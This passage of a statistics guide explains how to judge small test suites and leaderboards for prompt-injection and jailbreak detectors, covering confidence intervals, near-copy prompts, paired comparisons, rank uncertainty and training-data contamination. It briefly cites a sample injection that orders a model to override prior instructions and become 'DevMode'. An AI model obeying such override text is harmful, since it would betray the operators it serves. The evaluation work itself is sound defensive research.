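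Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares interval methods on synthetic and real test results, also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no scores. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the score. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

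(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 115 of 128, the Wilson interval is centred on 88.7% and extends 5.3 percentage points on either side, from 83.4% to 94.0%. Its limits differ from those of the simple interval by only about one percentage point, because 89.8% is not very close to 100%. For the 6 false alarms among 128 safe prompts in the same invented test, the Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 9.8%, so its upper limit is more than four times its lower one.

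F1 combines both kinds of error, so its standard error has no equally simple formula. An approximation from the two standard errors gives an interval of about 0.89 to 0.96 for the detector's F1 of 0.92. A table that reports F1 to three decimal places from a test this size therefore includes at least one digit too many.

These intervals cover only sampling error, and they assume the examples were drawn at random. Operators usually write their prompts or choose them from existing datasets, and some labels are wrong. The uncertainty about a detector's performance in a product is therefore larger than the interval, often by an unknown amount.

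### No false alarms in 128

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder in a medical journal, addresses surgeons who report series of operations with no deaths. It credits the statistician James Hanley with explaining in 1983 what such a record implies about the risk of death. The same reasoning applies to a detector that flags none of 128 safe prompts.

If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1% and 128 prompts, that chance is 0.99¹²⁸, or 28%, so a clean result would be quite ordinary. The chance falls to 2.5% when f is 2.8%. That is the upper limit of the exact two-sided 95% interval:

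1 − 0.025^(1/128) = 0.028

A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of examples and gives 2.3%. This figure is lower because the rule allows a 5% chance of error on one side instead of 2.5%.

A detector that raises no false alarms on 128 safe examples could therefore still raise about 28,000 a day on a service with a million safe messages daily. It could also raise fewer than a hundred, and the test result is consistent with both. A tester would need 368 safe examples with no false alarms to lower the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 1%, and 3,688 to lower it to 0.1%.

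A very low published rate can rest on a single example. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a paper on a new detector, reports a false positive rate of 0.42%, which is 1 of 238 safe examples. The Wilson interval runs from 0.07% to 2.3%, and one more false alarm would have doubled the rate. The paper compares this with 35.71%, or 85 of 238, for a language model used without special training. The gap is far larger than sampling error would explain, but the sample is too small to support two decimal places in the 0.42% figure.

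A large test set can still contain very few safe examples. Oblakov and colleagues warn that their false positive rate for English responses is based on 26 safe examples in a set of 999. Even if a detector flagged none of the 26, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 13%.

### AUROC and the threshold for 1%

AUROC compares the score of every unsafe prompt with that of every safe one. With 128 of each, there are 16,384 pairs. The result is less precise than that number may suggest, because each prompt appears in 128 pairs, so one unusual prompt affects many comparisons.

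Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derived a standard error that allows for this. They were writing for radiologists, who needed to know how many scans to include in a comparison of imaging methods. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ unsafe and n₀ safe examples, the formula is:

SE = √([A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀))

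Q₁ is the probability that two random unsafe examples both outscore one random safe example, and Q₂ is the probability that one random unsafe example outscores two random safe ones. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that A / (2 − A) and 2A² / (1 + A) are good and slightly cautious approximations. For an AUROC of 0.90 these give 0.818 and 0.853. With 128 examples per class the formula becomes:

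SE = √((0.09 + 127 × 0.0082 + 127 × 0.0426) / 16,384) = 0.020

The 95% interval is therefore about 0.86 to 0.94. When the AUROC is very high, a symmetric interval can extend past 1, the maximum possible value. For an AUROC of 0.99, the standard error is 0.0063, so the upper limit would be 1.002. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval in such cases.

Setting a threshold for a false positive rate of 1% is less precise still, because 1% of 128 is 1.28 examples. Suppose the three highest scores among the safe prompts are 0.97, 0.81 and 0.64. A detector that flags everything above 0.81 raises one false alarm, a rate of 0.8%. If it flags everything above 0.64, it raises two, a rate of 1.6%. The threshold therefore depends on one or two unusual prompts. If the prompt at 0.97 were an unsafe one mislabelled as safe, removing it would lower the threshold for one false alarm from 0.81 to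 0.64. The reported detection rate "at 1%" would probably rise with no change to the detector.

If a tester sets the threshold at the second-highest score among the 128 safe prompts, the true false positive rate on new messages will be between 0.2% and 4.3% in 95% of such tests. This assumes that the new messages resemble the test prompts and that no scores are tied. A million safe messages would then produce between about 1,900 and 43,000 false alarms.

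### Near copies count for less

All the calculations so far assume that each example adds independent information, but many test sets include variations of the same prompt, such as White Circle's automatically reworded jailbreaks. For example, a suite of 128 prompts might consist of 16 harmful requests, each worded eight ways. If a detector gives the same verdict on all eight wordings of each request, its score is only as precise as one from 16 independent examples.

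Most real cases lie somewhere between 16 and 128. Survey statisticians calculate a design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of examples in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a group. ρ is 0 if two wordings of the same request are no more likely to get the same result than two unrelated prompts, and 1 if they always get the same result. The effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the design effect. With eight wordings of each request and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so the 128 prompts give about as much information as 28 independent ones. The interval for a detection rate of 89.8% then widens from 83–94% to about 74–97%.

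Miller measured how much grouping related questions affects the standard error in three general tests of language models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about the same passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the design effect, which is the square of Miller's ratio of standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error with grouping, relative to without | Equivalent number of independent questions |
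|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,890 |

MGSM's ratio corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. At that value, 128 prompts in groups of eight would give about as much precision as 43 independent prompts. No estimate of ρ is available for jailbreak wordings, and it could well be higher for prompts that differ only in a few symbols.

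A tester who has the verdict on each example can calculate the clustered standard error directly instead of guessing ρ. Miller's formula multiplies the two results' deviations from the average for every pair of examples in the same group, sums these products, divides the sum by n² and adds it to the ordinary squared standard error. Two wordings in a group therefore increase the standard error if the detector catches both or misses both. This method also needs enough groups, and sixteen would be a weak basis for it. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow on small tests.

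Oblakov and colleagues' set of altered requests, for example, has 2,756 harmful prompts, but the researchers made them by altering 345 originals in eight ways. In one run, HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 339 of the prompts, or 12.3%. The interval around that rate would be 11% to 14% if all 2,756 counted as independent, and 9% to 16% if each original counted only once. The right width is probably somewhere between these, because some alterations are much harder than others. The detector missed 30.7% of the informally reworded requests.

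Shared templates are harder to spot than near copies. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) presents a detector for injections hidden in retrieved documents. Rai compared four-word sequences in the training and test examples and found no near copies. However, the most similar pair contained the same attack, an order to override previous instructions and become "DevMode", once in a paper's abstract and once in a list of symptoms. The language model that wrote the examples used a limited range of attacks and mostly varied the surrounding text. Rai reports that the detector caught 99.4% of 311 attacks, with an interval of 97.7% to 99.8% that treats all 311 as independent. If many of them share a template, the interval should be wider.

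Running a detector several times on the same prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Three runs on 128 prompts produce 384 verdicts, but they still cover only 128 prompts. Repetition reduces the effect of randomness in the detector's output, as Miller explains, but not the uncertainty that comes from which prompts were selected for the test.

### Perfect scores on small categories

Many developers also report scores for each type of attack. *Prompt Injection Guard*, alvi42's model card (a developer's page about a model) for a prompt-injection detector, gives an F1 of 1.0000 for three categories, which means the detector labelled every example in them correctly. The lower limits below come from the exact two-sided interval, by the same reasoning as for zero false alarms.

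| Category | Examples | Reported F1 | Lowest true share correct that fits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking the system prompt | 12 | 1.0000 | 74% |
| Jailbreak | 26 | 1.0000 | 87% |
| Direct injection | 92 | 1.0000 | 96% |

A detector that misclassifies one in four system-prompt attacks would still label all 12 examples correctly about 3% of the time. The four decimal places are also misleading, because a single error among the 12 examples would have lowered F1 from 1 to at most 0.957.

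The card gives an interval of 0.992 to 0.998 for the whole test set of 1,754 examples, and alvi42 removed near copies from the data before dividing it. But the interval is little guide to the small categories, since 1,566 of the examples are in one labelled "unknown". Calculating a separate interval for a small category by the same method, the bootstrap, would not have helped. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results, so if all 12 answers in a category are correct, every sample is too, and the interval has zero width. Rai handles a similar case better. The detector recognised one of the six test examples labelled "suspicious", and Rai reports this rate of 16.7% with its Wilson interval, 3.0% to 56.4%, and calls it too noisy to support a strong claim.

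Dividing 128 unsafe prompts among the 14 harm categories of a dataset such as BeaverTails would leave about nine in each. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is exactly 90% in all 14. On average, it would score 100% in about five categories and 78% or less in about three. A reader could mistake these chance differences for real strengths and weaknesses.

### What larger tests add, and what 128 examples can settle

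The next table gives 95% intervals for tests of different sizes, assuming independent examples. The first two score columns use Wilson intervals, the third uses the exact limit, and the last uses Hanley and McNeil's formula. The closest possible results to 90% and 1% with 128 examples are 115/128 and 1/128.

| Examples per class | Detection rate of 90% | Width in points | False positive rate of 1% | Upper limit after no false alarms | AUROC of 0.90 |
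|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 83.4–94.0% | 10.6 | 0.1–4.3% | 2.8% | 0.86–0.94 |
| 500 | 87.1–92.3% | 5.3 | 0.4–2.3% | 0.74% | 0.88–0.92 |
| 2,000 | 88.6–91.2% | 2.6 | 0.6–1.5% | 0.18% | 0.89–0.91 |
| 10,000 | 89.4–90.6% | 1.2 | 0.8–1.2% | 0.04% | 0.896–0.904 |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many examples. When a classifier raises no false alarms, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate falls faster, and doubling the number of safe examples roughly halves it. An operator who can add only a few hundred examples will therefore often gain most by adding safe ones, which are also usually easier to collect.

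Some well-known suites have fewer than 128 examples per class. *SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue page from the Stanford lab AIMS, lists the suite of the same name at 100 items and marks it as saturated, meaning that most entrants already score near the maximum. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard both have a detection rate of 99% on it, and the interval for 99 of 100 is 94.6% to 99.8%.

A suite with 128 examples per class is large enough to find gross failures. A few dozen examples are enough to reveal an adapter that reverses the labels, or a threshold so high that the detector flags almost nothing. In Rai's test, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 69% of safe texts, many of them ordinary instructions in documentation. If it had flagged 88 of 128 safe texts, the interval would have been 60% to 76%, ample evidence that the detector was unsuitable for that use. Oblakov and colleagues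 found a similar failure with only 71 safe role-play replies. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 40 of them, which gives an interval of 45% to 67%, far above the 3% to 6% for its Russian development set.

A small suite can also refute a claim of a very low error rate, even though it could never confirm one. If a vendor's advertised false positive rate of 0.2% were correct, four or more false alarms among 128 independent safe prompts would occur only about once in 7,000 tests, so a buyer who saw four would have good reason to doubt that the rate applied to such prompts. Seeing no false alarms would not confirm the rate. That result has a chance of about 77% if the true rate is 0.2%, but it still occurs about one time in 13 if the true rate is 2%, so the test could not rule out a rate ten times the advertised one.

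## How sure is the order of the rows?

A detector's rank depends on the gaps between its score and nearby scores. The confidence interval around a single score is a poor guide to how certain those gaps are, because the detectors normally label the same prompts, so an unusually easy or hard set of prompts tends to raise or lower their scores together.

### Comparing two detectors prompt by prompt

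Suppose detector A labels 237 of 256 prompts correctly and detector B labels 231. Their 95% intervals are 88.7% to 95.2% and 86.0% to 93.3%. The wide overlap does not settle whether A is better, because each interval allows for the chance that the suite contains unusually easy or hard prompts, and such prompts tend to raise or lower both scores together.

Only prompts that one detector gets right and the other gets wrong give information about which is better. The same two total scores can come from very different patterns of disagreement.

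| Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Both wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 231 | 19 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 10 | 221 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 19 | 212 | 0 | 0.45 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test. If A and B were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be right when they disagree, as in a coin toss. In the middle row, they disagree on 26 prompts and A is right on 16 of them. A coin tossed 26 times gives a split at least that uneven 33% of the time, so this is little evidence that A is better. In the top row, A is right on every prompt that B gets right, and on six more. Six tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time, below the customary limit of 5%, although the two intervals are the same as in the middle row.

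A test designed for two separate samples would not account for these patterns. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, calls such a test "both invalid and less powerful" when every system labels the same documents.

McNemar's test needs each detector's output on each prompt, but most tables give only totals. In *Semalith v1.4* (2026), the developers of a prompt-injection detector use the test to compare it with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on the 16 test sets for which they had per-prompt results from both. However, they ran it on version 1.3 and expect the conclusions to hold for version 1.4 because the scores they compared changed by at most 1.3 points. Two versions can have nearly the same total and be right on different prompts, so similar scores don't guarantee that the conclusions still hold.

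### How many prompts a small gap needs

A test has 80% power for a given gap if it would find a significant difference in 80% of repetitions when the gap is real. For two detectors tested on the same prompts, the number of prompts needed is roughly:

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

Here δ is the true gap in accuracy, d is the share of prompts on which the detectors disagree, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For a gap of two points and 10% disagreement, n is 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 1,960. If each detector were tested on a separate sample, and the true accuracies were 90% and 92%, each sample would need about 3,200 prompts.

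The same formula gives the smallest gap that a suite can reliably detect, 2.80 × √(d/n). With 256 prompts and 10% disagreement, this is 5.5 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from video question answering. Two systems disagreed on 35 of 200 items, 18 one way and 17 the other. The smallest detectable gap was 8.3 points, so the finding of "no significant difference" did not rule out a sizeable one.

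A 10% disagreement rate is realistic for safety classifiers. When two detectors give different yes-or-no labels, exactly one of them is right, so studies of agreement between detectors also show how often this happens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 differed on 14 of 200 responses (7%), seven in each direction. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 for WildGuard and Llama Guard, and 0.47 to 0.48 when either is paired with ShieldGemma. Given how often each detector flagged a response, these kappas correspond to disagreement of roughly 10% for the first pair and 14–16% for the other two. Detecting a two-point gap takes about 1,370 prompts at 7% disagreement and about 3,140 at 16%.

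*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this reasoning to two leaderboards for general language models. On the first, five models and four tests gave 40 pairwise comparisons, and in 11 of them the test had too few items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These 11 included all seven gaps of two points or less and none of the 23 gaps above five points. The second leaderboard uses the 12,032 questions of the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and even that was too few for four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten. The paper's standard is stricter than ordinary significance because it requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors, or a p-value of about 0.005, so some of the pairs that failed it would still count as significant.

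Kotawala also found that standard power calculators are easy to misuse. For true accuracies of 65% and 60% and a moderate correlation between the two models' results, the correct number of items needed is 1,028. A user who applies the usual correction for paired data gets 515 from three of the five calculators and formulas tested.

Grouped questions make the order less certain. When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six. The fourth and fifth models are 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 questions would resolve without clustering. Because the gap comes largely from a few subjects, clustering raises the requirement to 13,621.

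A long table also contains many pairs of systems, and some will appear to differ by chance. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, has up to 276 pairs, and notes that testing them all would lower the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to about 0.0002. For two systems that disagree on 10% of 1,000 harmful prompts, the smallest detectable gap would rise from 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points. *BELLS-O* therefore tests only the five systems with the highest detection rates on each dataset. Even among these, two comparisons were no longer significant after the analysis allowed for related jailbreak prompts.

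### A lead of 0.0017

In its index of jailbreak detectors, Guardrails AI gives its own detector, Detect Jailbreak, a score of 0.8118 and Claude 3 Haiku a score of 0.8101. The company calls its detector the "top performer of all guardrails tested". The index's front page shows the winning score as 0.81, which is also Claude 3 Haiku's score when rounded to two decimal places.

On a suite of 256 prompts, each prompt accounts for 0.0039 of accuracy, so a gap of 0.0017 would be less than half a prompt. The index is larger, listing 2,950 samples, all under types of attack. It gives no separate count of harmless prompts, although Guardrails AI must have used some because it discusses false positives. If the scores were accuracies on those 2,950 samples, the gap would be five samples. Even if the detectors differed only on those five, McNemar's test would give p = 0.06.

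The scores are probably F1, since Guardrails AI cites Max F1 in its conclusion. If Detect Jailbreak flags about as many prompts as there are attacks, catching eight more attacks or raising about twelve fewer false alarms would account for its whole lead of 0.0017. The detectors almost certainly disagree on far more prompts than that, since Guardrails AI reports that Claude 3 Haiku excels at catching threats but raises many more false positives. If they disagreed on 10% of prompts, it would take about 270,000 prompts to establish a lead that small. This estimate treats F1 as if it were accuracy.

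Choosing the best threshold on the test data could also produce a lead this small, particularly if Claude 3 Haiku gave only yes-or-no answers and so had no threshold to adjust.

The same rough calculation supports some of the order. The third-placed detector scores 0.7398, seven points behind the leading two, and detecting a gap that large takes only about 160 prompts. The third and fourth are 0.0067 apart, which would take about 17,500. Readers can be fairly confident that two detectors are ahead of the rest on these prompts, but not about which of the two is better. Guardrails AI says in *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* that it has released the dataset and code, so an outsider should be able to rerun the top two and compare them prompt by prompt.

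### The winner's curse

Suppose 20 detectors all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 256 prompts, the standard error of each score is 1.9 points. If the detectors' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 93.5% on average, which is 1.87 standard errors above its true accuracy. Its accuracy on new prompts is still 90%. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. An entrant who submits many versions of one detector benefits from luck in the same way.

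Testing every detector on the same prompts reduces the effect. If a suite happens to be easy, all 20 scores rise together and the order stays the same. Among equally accurate detectors, only luck that differs between them can put one ahead, and the size of that luck depends on how often they disagree. If d is the rate of disagreement, the winner's expected excess is 1.87 × √(d/2n). Independent errors at 90% accuracy mean 18% disagreement, which gives the 3.5 points above. At 10% disagreement the excess falls to 2.6 points, for an expected winning score of 92.6%. Shared luck can still make every score in the table too high or too low.

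Real detectors differ in accuracy, and luck matters less when the leader is well ahead. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models with independent results on 500 tasks. When the true accuracies were 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43.4% of the time, and the winner's score was on average 1.2 points higher than its true accuracy. When they were 50% and 60%, this average error was less than 0.01 points.

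### Rank probabilities, tiers and corrected scores

Xu and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER). It gives a corrected score for each position, the probability of each model taking each rank, and tiers of models that the data can't clearly separate. All three come from one bootstrap. The software draws tasks at random from the test set, with replacement, ranks all the models on those tasks, and repeats this thousands of times. Each drawn task keeps the results of every model, so the method preserves the tendency of models to fail on the same tasks.

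The draws are deliberately smaller than the test set. An ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the test has and treats the observed gaps between models as real, so a model that scored well by luck in the original test tends to win in the resamples too. Smaller draws are noisier, so small gaps matter less. By default, Xu and colleagues draw N^0.9 tasks from a test of N tasks, or 147 from a test of 256.

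The next table applies the method to five invented detectors. Each pair disagrees on 26 of the 256 prompts, and A and B are the pair from the middle row of the McNemar example. The shares are normal approximations to what a very large number of draws would give.

| Detector | Correct | Accuracy | Share of first places | 80% rank interval | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 237 | 92.6% | 74% | 1–2 | 1 |
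| B | 231 | 90.2% | 16% | 1–4 | 1 |
| C | 229 | 89.5% | 8% | 2–4 | 1 |
| D | 225 | 87.9% | 2% | 2–4 | 1 |
| E | 215 | 84.0% | under 0.1% | 5 | 2 |

A detector's rank interval leaves out the highest 10% and lowest 10% of its ranks. To form tiers, the software starts with the leader and keeps adding the next detector as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The intervals of A, B, C and D all include second place, so they share a tier. E's interval contains only fifth place, so E starts a new tier.

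The score correction uses the same draws. Suppose that in one of them A gets 134 of 147 prompts right and B gets 136, more than any other detector. B wins with 92.5%, an excess of 2.3 points over its full-suite score of 90.2%. The software averages the winner's excess across all draws and multiplies the average by √(147/256), because luck affects scores less on the full suite than on a smaller draw. Here the correction is 0.8 points, which lowers the leading score from 92.6% to about 91.8%.

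Tiers are a summary and can disagree with pairwise tests. A and D share a tier although McNemar's test gives p = 0.03 for that pair, while D and E are in different tiers although the test gives p = 0.08. A's 74% is the share of draws in which A ranks first. Those draws come from a suite on which A already did well, so the figure does not mean that A has a 74% chance of being the best detector.

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 tests of general models and coding agents. Five of them show the range of results.

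| Test | Tasks | Models | Leading score | Corrected score | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 |
| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 81 | 86.72% | 85.61% | 2 |
| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 |
| Tau2, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 98.07% | 1 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, two models tie for first. Each takes about 30% of first places, and the third model takes 26%. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. In 12 of the 14 tests, the leading tier contains more than one model. But a small test can still have a clear leader. The telecom test has only 114 tasks, yet it separates its leader from six rivals.

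To check the corrections, Xu and colleagues split each test in half at random 200 times. They ranked the models on one half, corrected the scores, and compared the corrected scores with the same models' scores on the other half. The correction reduced the average error for the top-ranked model from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true accuracies were known, it reduced the top-ranked model's average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points. Neither check covered the rank intervals.

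The result depends on several settings. Widening the rank intervals from 80% to 95% enlarges the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified from 13 models to 24. When 100 models are exactly tied, draws smaller than the default would be considerably more accurate. The correction can be too large when the leader is well ahead. In the simulation with accuracies of 50% and 60%, it removed 0.18 points although the true bias was almost zero. None of the 14 tests ranks safety classifiers, but the method needs only a table of per-item results, so an operator could apply it unchanged to detectors.

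### Rank intervals across datasets

Many tables average several datasets, and a detector that leads on one may trail on another. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) estimates where a model is likely to rank on a dataset that the table does not include.

The method first ranks the models on each dataset separately. A paired test compares each pair of models, and Holm's procedure makes the significance thresholds stricter to account for the number of comparisons. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. For the five invented detectors, using McNemar's exact test for each pair gives 95% intervals of ranks 1–4 for A, B and C, 1–5 for D and 4–5 for E. These intervals are more cautious than RULER's 80% intervals.

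The software then combines the intervals from the separate datasets into one interval for a new dataset. For each model, it sorts the best possible ranks and the worst possible ranks and cuts off a chosen share at each end. With 40 datasets, as in GuardBench, cutting 5% from each end removes the most extreme value on each side. The resulting interval contains the model's true rank on a new dataset at least 85% of the time, which is 100% minus the 10% cut off and the 5% error allowed within each dataset. This guarantee assumes that all the datasets, including the new one, are independent draws from the same source. GuardBench fits this assumption poorly because four of its datasets are translations of the same prompts.

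A table with few datasets can support only a weak guarantee. The comparison by Artificial Analysis has three datasets, so the method must allow at least 50% error across datasets. The guarantee is then at most 45% once the usual 5% for each dataset is included.

Neuhof and Benjamini first tested the method on simulated tables with 10 or 30 models and 20 or 60 datasets. When some models were truly tied, their intervals for single datasets contained the true ranks 98.4% of the time, while bootstrap intervals did so only 66.1% of the time. Without ties, the bootstrap reached 98.4%. Operators who use a simple bootstrap may therefore get unreliable rank intervals at the top of a table, where near-ties are common.

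Neuhof and Benjamini then applied the method to 44 prediction models on 51 datasets from TabArena, a leaderboard for models that work on tables of data. Two leading models had identical overall intervals for different reasons. One had wide intervals on most datasets, while the other was precisely ranked on some and poorly ranked on others. In a second experiment, with 15 language models and the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, the abstract algebra questions could not separate any of the models, while the macroeconomics questions divided them into clear groups. In both experiments, they allowed 50% error across datasets, so the intervals they display have a guarantee of only 45%. A product team would probably want a higher guarantee, which would mean wider intervals.

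### Tables that people check as results arrive

Ordinary rank intervals assume that the operator fixes the number of prompts in advance and checks the results once. An operator who instead checks the standings after every batch, and stops when the order seems clear, is more likely to get a false result by chance. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times during each run. Ordinary rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% of runs with McNemar's test and 51% with another common test. With a single planned check, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

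Their alternative measures evidence by an imaginary gambler's winnings. For every ordered pair of models, A and B, the gambler starts with one unit and bets a fixed fraction of the current total that A will do better than B on the next item. With a fraction of 0.25, each item that only A gets right multiplies the total by 1.25, and each that only B gets right multiplies it by 0.75. If A is no better than B, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the betting lasts and however often the total is checked.

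The method averages the totals of five gamblers who bet fractions from 0.03 to 0.5 of their money. On the 16-to-10 split of disagreements between A and B, the average total reaches about 1.4. On a 6-to-0 split, which is significant under McNemar's test, it reaches about 4. An operator who wants to be able to check the results at any time has to wait for stronger evidence than McNemar's test requires.

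To rank a whole table, Khosravi and Huo start with every possible ordering of the models, including ties. If an ordering is true, certain gamblers should lose, so they discard it once those gamblers have won enough on average. They report only what is true in all the remaining orderings. In the simulation with six tied models and 200 looks, this method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

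They also tested the method on the results of 395 language models on six benchmarks. Halfway through MMLU, it had established 50% of the true pairwise differences among the top twenty models, but on ARC-Challenge, a science test, it had established none. By the end the figures were 99% and 82%. The method can also save computation by letting an operator stop testing a model once its status is clear. Identifying the top three of the 395 models took 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation. At a planned halfway look, the method lost little precision compared with the strongest ordinary procedure. It established at least as many differences on five benchmarks and trailed by four percentage points on the sixth.

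In these experiments, a model's true rank is its rank on the complete benchmark. The results therefore show when an operator has tested enough of that benchmark, but not whether the order would hold on a different one. The method also accepts open-ended random samples of prompts, which would support a claim about the order beyond a single benchmark. Its main limitation for public tables of detectors is that the list of models must be fixed before testing begins, so it does not cover new entries, which are the most common change to such tables.

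### Choosing one detector anyway

A product team that has to deploy something can still use an unresolved ranking. If two detectors cost the same and behave alike in every other way, the one with the higher score is the better guess, whatever the p-value. A wrong guess between close rivals also loses little accuracy. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues with accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5%, the higher-scoring model was actually the worse one 43.4% of the time, but the average loss from choosing it was only about 0.2 points.

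Detectors seldom cost the same, so a team deciding whether A is worth twice the price of B needs to know how large A's advantage might be. A scored 2.3 points higher than B, but the 95% interval from the paired results runs from 1.5 points in B's favour to 6.2 in A's. A team that already uses B could reasonably stay with it, and a team with strict limits on speed or false alarms could use those limits to choose among A, B, C and D. The corrected score also matters after the choice, because a team that plans its human review around the winner's published accuracy will probably have too few reviewers.

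A vendor who advertises first place cannot rely on this objection. The vendor chose to claim superiority, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that the lead is more than luck.

A team can often settle a close choice between two detectors by testing them on its own messages, at moderate cost. It can run both on 1,960 unlabelled messages and have people label only those on which the detectors disagree, about 196 at a disagreement rate of 10%, because labelling the rest would not change the difference in accuracy. If unsafe messages are rare, the team should also add enough of them to compare detection rates. Otherwise, the result will mostly reflect which detector raises fewer false alarms.

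## Do scores on one probe suite carry over to others?

Confidence intervals and rank intervals mostly show how results might change with more prompts from the same source. They give little information about prompts from a different source, on which a detector may do far worse because of contamination, surface cues and missing attack types.

A detector's training data is contaminated when it contains test examples or near copies of them. Suppose a detector has memorised 30 of the 100 attacks in a suite. It catches all 30, along with 49 of the other 70 (70%), and scores 79%. On a new suite of the same kind, it would score 70%.

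A surface cue is a detail of wording or layout that happens to separate attacks from harmless prompts in one suite. If every attack in a suite contains the word "ignore" and no harmless prompt does, a detector that looks only for that word scores 100%. The same detector would flag a harmless message such as "Please ignore my previous email" and miss any attack that doesn't contain the word.

A suite may also lack whole types of attack. If it includes only attacks that users type into a chat window, a high score is no evidence that a detector can find instructions hidden in a web page. In an extreme case, HiveTrace's developers tested 15 detectors on harmful requests from StrongREJECT (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026, *GLiNER Guard*). Protect AI's second prompt-injection detector had an F1 of 0.6 out of 100, and HiveTrace's own GLiNER Guard Omni had 99.7. Protect AI built its detector to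 find injections, so the low score shows only that this suite tests something else.

### Near copies in the training data

Protect AI's detectors also illustrate the risk of contamination. Behring (2026), an individual developer, found in the public test *prompt-injection-detection-prototype* that both versions had been trained on deepset's collection of prompt injections and Lakera's Gandalf collection. Both collections are popular test sets and are among the 16 in Gate AI's evaluation. A high score for Protect AI on either could come partly from memorization, unless the tester used only examples that Protect AI had left out of training.

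Test examples can also be in the pretraining data of the language model a detector is built on. Goehausen and Sousa think that public sets such as deepset's and BIPIA are almost certainly in the pretraining data of modern language models. They call this a property of the whole field, but it need not affect all detectors equally. Protect AI's detector is built on DeBERTaV3, which dates from 2021, and deepset published its collection in 2023. A detector built on a newer model could therefore have an advantage over Protect AI's on that collection.

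Near copies cause a similar problem when developers train and test on parts of the same collection, as Goehausen and Sousa did with Gate AI. They assigned examples to the five parts of their data at random, row by row. Two near copies of an attack then have an 80% chance of landing in different parts, in which case the detector trains on one and is tested on the other. With eight wordings of the same request, this is almost certain to happen.

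To estimate the effect, Goehausen and Sousa also split the examples by group:

1. Their software cuts each prompt into overlapping sequences of five characters.
2. It compares prompts by dividing the number of sequences found in both by the number found in either. Two prompts with 100 sequences each, 90 of them shared, score 90/110, or 0.82.
3. Prompts that score about 0.8 or more join the same group, as do pieces of the same long document. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go together.
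4. Each group goes whole into one of the five parts, and the share of attacks stays roughly equal across the parts.

Both runs use the same model and settings, so subtracting the grouped-split F1 from the row-split F1 estimates how much near copies add to the score. Constellation Network says that this check "catches" a model that relies on near copies, but the paper's text and tables don't give the size of the gap. Even a gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because no prompt in the collection was long enough to need cutting into pieces. If near copies were also rare, the two splits would be almost the same test, as Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge. Comparing prompts by characters also misses paraphrases and translations.

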